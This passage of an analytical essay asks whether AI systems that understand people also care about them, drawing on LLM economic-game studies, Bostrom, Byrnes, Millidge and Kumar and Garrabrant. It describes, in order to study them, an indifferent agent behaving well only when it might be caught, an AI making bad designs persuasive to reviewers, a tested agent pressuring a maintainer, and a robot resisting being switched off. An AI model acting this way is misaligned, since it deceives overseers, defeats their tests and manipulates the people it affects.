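Cooperation can also depend on reciprocity. In de Melo's experiment, both the generous and the extortionate partner gained when the model cooperated, so a model with a fixed concern for its partner had a similar reason to cooperate with each. But cooperation fell from 91.2 per cent with the generous partner to 17.7 per cent with the extortionate one, so much of it depended on how the partner behaved. Many people would likewise say that they care about others but won't let themselves be exploited.

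An agent's concern for others may also come from its instructions. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B play the Dictator Game. The model gave away 46.4 per cent of the money by default, 49.1 per cent when the prompt called it a "generous" decision maker, and 22.1 per cent when the prompt called it "selfish". The word "selfish" was therefore enough to take the model from well above the human average, about 28 per cent, to below it.

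Zhang and colleagues then looked for the internal features that differed most between the generous and selfish prompts. When they changed those features under a prompt that used neither word, the model's giving also changed. The same adjustment worked in other games. In one where an investor trusts a partner with money, average investment rose from 16.4 per cent of the model's funds to 43.2 per cent, or fell to 2.8 per cent when they adjusted the features the other way. The adjustment hardly affected the model's answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it had not just made the model give higher or lower numbers in general.

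This suggests that Llama has something fairly general that governs generosity, and isn't only repeating a memorised answer to the Dictator Game. It would also give developers another way to make a model more generous. But the researchers found the features by asking the model to play a generous or a selfish character, so the features may only control how it plays a role, and not how generous it is otherwise.

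Imitation can produce the same generosity. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes a theory that people give in the Dictator Game because breaking the norm of an equal split feels bad. In this theory, the discomfort grows the further someone departs from the norm, and it is stronger in people who tend to follow rules. Someone could feel it without caring what happens to the recipient, and a model trained on thousands of descriptions of equal splits could learn the norm without the discomfort. Learning the norm this way would explain why GPT-4o reliably gives exactly half.

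*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found another humanlike effect. Reasoning models, like people, gave more after researchers induced sadness in them than they did in a neutral state. A model that has learned how sad people behave would also do this, so the effect isn't clear evidence of fellow feeling. Older models in de Melo's study didn't cooperate reliably even in a version of the game where cooperating was best for them whatever the partner did, so they may not have been weighing anyone's payoffs, including their own.

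A deeper problem with all these games is that a language model has no obvious use for points, so giving them away may not be a sacrifice. A choice shows how much an agent cares about others only if the agent gives up something it wants. A better test would use something that the model's training has led it to pursue. For example, an assistant could be given a task that it can finish sooner by deleting a stranger's files, with nobody checking and nothing in the prompt about being considerate. The tester could then vary how much the files matter to their owner. If the assistant takes the slower route more often as the loss to the stranger grows, it is acting as if it gives the stranger's welfare some weight.

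### Whether caring needs feelings or something at stake

Some philosophers would say that an assistant could pass this test every time and still not really care. John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He thought that following an ordinary story requires a sense of what it is like to have something to lose, because stories are full of embarrassment, pride and disappointment. Language models have since become good at answering questions about such stories, which counts against that claim if understanding means giving the right answers. But a model can explain why a character is ashamed without being capable of shame, so his point about caring still stands.

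*Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a philosophy talk, draws on the late work of Daniel Dennett and on Terrence Deacon, who studies how purposes arise in nature. It develops a related view, that real caring has to be built from parts that themselves care in simpler ways, as living things seem to be. A corporation goes on pursuing profit when it replaces an employee, but a volunteer club's goals shift when it gains or loses members, because those goals are made up of what its members want. The talk likens AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, to the corporation. AlphaGo has a sophisticated model of the game but only a thin goal, and the talk suggests that language models may be similar. It allows that a machine could in principle care too, if its parts were organised in the right way.

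Someone could satisfy a corporation's profit motive by altering a spreadsheet, but to fool the club he would have to fool each member. Similarly, a robot whose concern for patients depends on one sensor reading could satisfy that concern by tampering with the sensor. Many separate concerns, each tied to the world in its own way, would be harder to satisfy falsely, which is a good reason not to rely on a single measure of welfare. But several independent checks might protect the robot equally well, just as outside auditors make a corporation harder to fool without caring about it. The club is also an imperfect model for a hospital robot because its goals change with its membership. A hospital would probably not want the robot's concern for patients to shift whenever a technician replaced a part.

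Having something at stake is also different from caring about others. The swindler has plenty at stake, including his income and his liberty, and this makes him more dangerous. In the formula, an agent's own stakes are part of its own payoff, and only φ determines how much anyone else's payoff matters to it. A robot that had to struggle to keep itself going would have something to lose, but it might also have a reason to resist being switched off. *Desire homuncularism* itself predicts that a system with "skin in the game" will fight harder for its goals.

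The functional view, on which concern is just the weight an objective gives to others' welfare, is more useful for predicting what a machine will do. The robot at 45° waits for the woman with the tray whether or not it feels anything. Feelings may still matter in people because they make concern hard to switch off. A father doesn't stop caring about his daughter because somebody calls him selfish. Llama gave away less than half as much after one such word, which is a good reason to say it doesn't really care, even if feelings are irrelevant. For a machine to really care, its concern would have to survive changes of wording, unfamiliar situations and chances to profit from dropping it.

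That standard may not satisfy a lonely patient who asks whether her companion robot cares about her. She may already know that it will bring her water, call a nurse and never cheat her. She may want to know whether it would be sad if she died, which she cannot learn from any weight in its objective.

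## Whether modelling other minds leads to caring about them, and whether some systems should not model them

If a machine that learned to understand people also came to care about them, developers could concentrate on its understanding, which is easier to test than its concern. Without such a link, each improvement in an indifferent machine's understanding of people makes it better at using them, and it may be safer to build some machines that hardly understand people at all.

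### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known argument against a link comes from Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Applied to the modelling of minds, the argument runs as follows:

1. Intelligence, in Bostrom's sense, is skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends.
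2. An agent can use this skill to pursue any goal, even counting the grains of sand on an island.
3. Modelling other minds is a kind of prediction.
4. An agent could therefore model other minds extremely well while its goal gave their welfare no weight.

Bostrom allows a few exceptions to his thesis that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an agent that urgently wanted to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. Neither exception rules out an intelligent agent that is indifferent to other minds.

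One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover that suffering is bad, and that this belief would move it to act. If David Hume was right that beliefs alone never motivate anyone, the objection fails. Bostrom argues that the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong. The agent might have another desire strong enough to override the belief, or it might plan brilliantly but lack whatever faculty people use to grasp moral facts.

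He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He could still be excellent at planning his week, though we may want to call him irrational. An indifferent machine ignores other people's pain in much the same way as this man ignores his future pain on Tuesdays.

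The thesis is persuasive, but it is only about what is possible. Bostrom points out that it doesn't imply that we can easily give an intelligent machine any goal we like. We also can't infer from it how often machines that understand people will be indifferent to them, because that depends on how people build the machines.

### Byrnes's argument that capable agents will be callous

Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, makes a claim about what is likely. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI that is far more capable than people. By a "ruthless sociopath" he means a system that lies and steals whenever this serves its goals and doesn't care whether anyone lives or dies. His argument has five steps:

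1. An AI that can run a company for years or found a new science must have some way of finding actions that work, because random actions would fail.
2. Only two ways work in practice. The AI can search for actions that bring about what it wants, or it can imitate skilled humans.
3. Search is ruthless by default, because it picks whatever best achieves the objective.
4. Imitation isn't ruthless by default, because the humans it copies aren't, but it can't take an AI far beyond what humans already know.
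5. Superintelligence will therefore rely on search, and it will be ruthless unless somebody invents a way to prevent this.

Byrnes argues that search is ruthless even when designers include people's happiness in the objective, because it turns "it's good if the human is happy" into a demand to make happiness as probable as possible by any means, including drugging the person. For example, a robot might have to maximise a patient's contentment, measured on a scale from 0 to 10. Bringing him tea would raise it to 6, telephoning his daughter to 8 and sedating him to 10. The robot will telephone his daughter if it doesn't know what sedatives do to people, but a better understanding of people would lead it to sedate him.

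Byrnes accepts that a capable agent doesn't have to be ruthless. People also search for ways to get what they want, but evolution gave most of them social instincts, which engineers don't yet know how to copy. He doesn't object to ruthless search in a program that plays chess or designs computer chips.

### Objections to Byrnes's argument

Readers of the post questioned several of these steps. One asked how Byrnes knew that search and imitation are the only options. Byrnes answered that ordinary programming can also achieve impressive things, but he would probably have heard of any other approach that could plausibly reach superintelligence. The fact that he hasn't is reasonable evidence about current research, but weaker evidence about methods nobody has thought of yet.

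A more serious objection is that search and imitation can be combined. Language models already learn both ways, and one commenter noted that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of their training. An optimist could therefore expect systems that pursue goals effectively but have fairly human goals, because they started by imitating humans.

Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years, to see whether they could invent new sciences as humans have done. They would need some way of deciding which new ideas to keep, or their errors would build up. Byrnes claims that these decisions would have to depend on results, so over the centuries the original human text would lose influence and ruthless search would take over.

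However, the humans who invented those sciences also had to judge ideas by results, and they kept caring about their children. Byrnes would say they did because their instincts are built in, whereas a language model's kindness is only a habit picked up from text.

Another reader suggested that developers could keep renewing the habit with character training, which teaches a model to behave like a described character, such as an honest one. Byrnes doubts that this would work for long. He argues that character training works now because people who write that they will be honest usually are. If everyone who wrote this then lied, the same training would produce a liar. As a model moved further from human writing, its promises would become a poorer guide to its behaviour.

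The argument is strong for an agent shaped entirely by its reward. Its implications for language models over the next few years are much less clear, because they depend on how quickly reinforcement learning erodes what the models learned from people. The economic games suggest that developers' choices partly determine the outcome, since which company trained a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its reasoning ability was.

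### Whether reward spreads from oneself to others

In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Millidge (2023) argues that modelling other minds is linked to caring about them, though he doesn't think modelling alone is enough to produce care. He expects any powerful learner to model other minds because doing so greatly improves its predictions. His example of a system that models minds without empathy is AIXI, an idealised mathematical agent that nobody could build. AIXI could simulate your mental state perfectly and feel nothing if it upset you.

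In Millidge's view, concern comes from the way an agent learns what to value:

1. An agent experiences few rewards compared with the number of situations it has to evaluate. It therefore learns a reward model, which predicts how rewarding a new situation would be.
2. The reward model works from the agent's internal description of a situation, not from the situation itself.
3. An efficient learner describes "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" in similar terms, since keeping a separate set of concepts for other people would take about twice the storage and twice the data.
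4. A reward model gives similar predictions for similar descriptions.
5. The agent will therefore dislike other people's pain to some extent, even if only its own pain ever costs it anything.

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the agent's description of an injury has two parts. P is 1 if somebody is in pain, and M is 1 if the pain is the agent's own. The reward model predicts

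reward = a × P + b × M,

and a and b both start at zero. Each time the agent hurts itself, it receives −10. Standard training changes a and b by equal amounts, because both P and M are 1, so they both end up at −5. When the agent first sees someone else get hurt, P is 1 and M is 0, and it predicts −5. It has half as much aversion to her pain as to its own.

Millidge thinks this explains why people empathise more with those who resemble them, and why rats have refused to pull a lever for food when doing so shocked another rat. An AI trained on human text might describe human experiences in terms similar to those it uses for its own. But it would run in a data centre and have no body like ours, which would make the descriptions less similar.

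Byrnes's *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) objects that the agent would soon learn better. Tofu and feta look alike, and a child who likes tofu may expect to like feta, but only until the first bite. In the same way, eating tofu yourself fills you up, and watching your friend Ahmed eat it doesn't. The calculation supports Byrnes. Each time the agent watches someone get hurt, it predicts −5 and receives 0, so training corrects the error:

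| What the agent has experienced | Prediction for its own pain | Prediction for another's pain |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own injuries | −10 | −5 |
| Its own injuries and many of other people's | −10 | 0 |

By the end, a is 0 and b is −10. The agent still applies the concept of pain to both people, so its understanding is intact, but it no longer minds when she is hurt.

In the discussion under his essay, Millidge agreed that strong training would probably remove the effect. He suggested that designers could detect it early and strengthen it, for example by stopping the reward model from correcting itself when the pain is someone else's. That could be useful, but the agent's concern would then come from the designers' choice rather than from its ability to model people. Byrnes similarly thinks that the human brain must have a special mechanism that keeps empathy from disappearing.

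### Concern inherited from human text

A language model's concern for others might instead come from imitating human writing, since most of the writers care about other people to some extent. If later training preserves that concern, the model will treat people considerately.

Bostrom discusses a similar idea for a much closer copy of a person, a human brain scanned and run on a computer. The copy might inherit the person's motives, and might keep some of them if engineers then made it more intelligent, but he warns that the copying or the later improvements could easily corrupt them. A language model copies only what people write, so it has less to inherit, and its developers then deliberately change it.

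Even a machine that perfectly inherited human concern would inherit its limits. People are often kind to their friends and cruel to their enemies, and they find it easy to ignore the suffering of farm animals. Byrnes wouldn't call such people ruthless sociopaths, but he agrees that a machine like them could be callous towards humans. How it treated us would depend largely on whether it saw us as friends.

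Inheritance is still the most plausible of the proposed links for current systems, since even Byrnes accepts that they aren't ruthless by default. But it links concern to imitation rather than to understanding. A model also learns to predict swindlers from the same text, and its understanding of people is equally useful whichever character it plays.

### Cooperation for gain

An indifferent agent may treat people well for years because it benefits from doing so. Suppose a robot and a nurse can each help the other once per shift. Helping takes 2 points from the helper and gives the other 5, so each gains 3 if both help. The nurse helps until the robot fails to help her, and then never helps it again. After each shift, the probability that they will work together again is δ.

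If the robot always helps, it can expect a total of

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

If the robot refuses on the first shift, it gets 5 from the nurse's help and nothing after that. When δ is 0.9, helping is worth 30 and refusing is worth 5, so it helps even if it gives no weight to her welfare. It would stop only if δ fell below 0.4.

Suppose the robot does care about the nurse, and counts each unit of her benefit as w units of its own. On a shift it knows to be the last, the robot loses 2 units by helping and values her benefit at 5w, so it helps if w is above 0.4. Both thresholds equal what the robot loses by helping divided by what the nurse gains. Someone who watches the robot help on an ordinary shift can't tell whether it helps because it expects to meet the nurse again or because it cares about her.

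| | Will probably work with her again (δ = 0.9) | Will never meet her again (δ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent robot (w = 0) | Helps | Refuses |
| Concerned robot (w = 0.5) | Helps | Helps |

The difference matters most when a machine no longer depends on people. If the hospital installs an automatic lift and an indifferent robot no longer relies on the nurse to open doors, it has no further reason to help her, although its objective has not changed.

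Cooperation might turn into real concern, however. Bostrom points out that an agent can miss out on good deals if others don't trust it. It might therefore adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let its partners check that it has this goal. A reader of Byrnes's post similarly said that people are good at spotting a friend who is only pretending. Byrnes thinks pretending is easy for anyone who doesn't find it emotionally draining, just as we can discuss a television character and the actor in the same conversation. If partners can't inspect the agent's goals, it only has to appear trustworthy.

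Some evidence suggests that people come to care about those whose happiness benefits them. *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* describes four online experiments, with 1,500 American adults, that tested whether people learn to value someone's happiness when it predicts their own reward. USC Dornsife, the college where the psychologists who ran them work, reports that the effect was subtle but lasted after the rewards stopped.

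Byrnes is sceptical that such habits last. As a child he wasn't allowed to drive, but he developed no lasting feeling that driving was wrong, and he started as soon as he was old enough. By the same reasoning, children would stop caring about their parents once they could support themselves, unless something else kept them caring. An effect that outlasts its reward in an online experiment could still fade over several years. It may also depend on instincts that machines don't have.

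### Conduct towards people who cannot respond

To distinguish concern from cooperation for gain, a tester needs to see how an agent treats someone who can't reward it, punish it or find out what it did. Suppose a robot finds that a sedated patient's blanket has slipped off during the night. The patient will remember nothing, there are no cameras, and nobody will come before morning. Putting the blanket back would take the robot a little time and bring it no benefit.

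Byrnes describes a human version of the test in a reply to a reader. A retired hospice nurse is alone with her dying daughter, cut off by a blizzard and without a phone. Byrnes expects that more than 90 per cent of people in her position would comfort the daughter, even though nobody would know if they didn't. The reader agreed, but attributed this to parental instinct and noted that many people choose not to look after their own parents. The test can therefore show that an agent cares about one person without showing that it cares about people in general.

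Such a test is harder to run on a capable machine, because the machine may suspect that somebody is watching. If p is the probability it gives to being found out and L is what it would then lose, an indifferent robot will replace the blanket whenever

p × L > cost of helping.

If being found out means that the hospital scraps the robot, L may be very large. If L is 1,000 and behaving well lowers the robot's payoff by 2, even a 0.3 per cent chance of discovery is enough to make behaving well the better choice. An indifferent robot could therefore behave perfectly on every test.

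Testers can avoid this problem by varying the patient's need and the chance of discovery separately. An indifferent robot will help more often as discovery becomes more likely, while a concerned robot will also help more often as the patient gets colder. The testers would have to keep the punishment the same in every case, since an indifferent robot may expect a harsher punishment for leaving a patient with hypothermia. They would also need to give the robot unfamiliar ways to help, to check that it isn't just following a rule about blankets.

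The same caution applies to harmful behaviour. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found an AI agent under test putting social pressure on a real software maintainer. Applying such pressure takes some social competence, because it works only on someone who has beliefs and cares what others think. But the maintainer refused, and the agent could have followed a standard trick from its training text without modelling what this maintainer believed.

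The agent's motive is even less clear. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and the Institute regarded the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. An agent that gave the maintainer's interests little or no weight could have acted this way without wishing the maintainer harm. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, the Institute was also unsure how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. If the agent thought the maintainer was invented, its behaviour is weak evidence of how it would treat someone it knew to be real.

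### Proposals to keep models of people out of a system

If understanding other minds doesn't lead a machine to care about them, a designer who can't make it care might try to limit what it understands. *Behaviorist genie*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes an AI that can't model minds in more detail than an approved set of simple models allows. A "genie" is an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user, and "behaviorist" refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who studied behaviour and avoided talk of inner mental states.

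Such an AI could still be extremely good at engineering, because it could model material objects without restriction. Arbital lists several dangers the AI might avoid. For example, it would be less able to manipulate its programmers and less likely to simulate a person in so much detail that the simulation could suffer.

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, recommend more research on safe systems that don't model people. Their main reason is that people can check such a system's work more independently. They imagine an AI that designs a public transport network for a new city. If it knows a lot about transport and little about people, a design that looks good to human reviewers probably is good. If it also knows what impresses reviewers, the design may look good because the AI has learned to please them.

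We can put numbers on this. Suppose that half of an AI's designs are good and that reviewers approve 90 per cent of the good ones. If the AI knows nothing about the reviewers, they mistakenly approve 20 per cent of the bad ones. The probability that an approved design is good is then

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) = 0.82.

If the AI has learned how to make bad designs persuasive and reviewers approve 80 per cent of them, the probability is

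0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40) = 0.53.

Approval is now hardly better than a coin toss. Leaving out models of people doesn't fully remove the problem, because developers who keep changing a system until its designs pass will eventually select some designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker because it acts less often.

They also worry about programming errors. A mistake that reverses an objective makes a puzzle-solver fail at puzzles, but it could make a machine built to maximise human welfare minimise it instead. A machine meant to have a weight w of 0.5 would have −0.5. Even if the objective is correct, caring makes a machine easier to threaten. A criminal could extort money from an AI that cares about patients by threatening to hurt them, but the threat would not affect an indifferent AI.

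### What such a system would lose

An AI that doesn't model people can hurt them without noticing. If a hospital asks it to cut the electricity bill, it might turn off the heating in an occupied ward. Designers could prevent this by telling it that human bodies need warmth, which doesn't require any knowledge of beliefs. They could also let a delivery robot learn how pedestrians make room for one another. Otherwise it would face the freezing robot problem, in which a robot stops in a crowd because it judges every path unsafe.

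However, some harms depend on what people believe. If the AI reorganises the medicine fridge to save space, the night nurse may give a patient the wrong drug because she expects everything to be where it was. The AI can foresee this only if it keeps some record of what she has seen. It could use the same record to work out what it could hide from her, so it is difficult to permit the useful kind of modelling and forbid the dangerous kind.

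An AI with no model of people would also have trouble following instructions, because it couldn't fill in what people leave unsaid. A nurse who says "clear the corridor" wants someone to move the trolleys, but probably not the patient waiting on one. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that people who try to state exactly what they want usually leave out something they care about. Correcting the AI's mistakes would also teach it what people approve of and what they notice.

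The restriction, which Arbital's article calls "very severe", would also be hard to enforce. The article suggests that the AI would need to recognise reliably when it was starting to model a person, or even something that people had affected, which in a city is almost everything. Human monitors could approve each new topic instead, but the AI might open a new one every second.

A comment beneath the article raises two doubts. The commenter would be shocked if developers gave up so much usefulness for safety, unless they were extremely well coordinated. The commenter also argues that if an AI is safe only as long as it doesn't think about people, something is badly wrong with it that will probably cause trouble in another way. Both points are fair, but the second is less worrying for a system with a narrow job, where complete indifference to people can be harmless. One of Byrnes's readers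 observed that the chess computer Deep Blue wouldn't have tried to blackmail its opponent or bribe a judge, because it considered only the board.

### Systems trained on human text

A restriction on modelling other minds comes too late for language models, because learning to predict text has already rewarded them for working out what writers and characters believe. Llama, for example, does this with its lookbacks. Removing every story from the training data wouldn't be enough, because instruction manuals, legal documents and jokes also reveal what people know and want. Kumar and Garrabrant note that even abstract puzzles contain some information about their designers.

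They suggest training an AI in a program-generated virtual environment, which would contain far less human behaviour to learn from. This could work for designing chips or materials, but it is much less promising for an assistant that has to read a doctor's notes or answer a patient's questions, since those jobs consist largely of understanding people.

Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that designers should decide early whether a system will model people, and that if it does, it should model them very well. This advice is sensible but incomplete, because a very accurate model of people makes an indifferent system more dangerous. Designers who include such a model also have to give the system some concern for the people it models.

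A hospital could divide the work between two systems. One could plan what goes where in the fridge using only temperatures, stock levels and expiry dates, and the other could tell the staff what has moved. The planner would have little opportunity to mislead anyone. The system that writes to the night nurse would still need to model what she believes, and the hospital would have to test whether it treats her well when nobody is checking.
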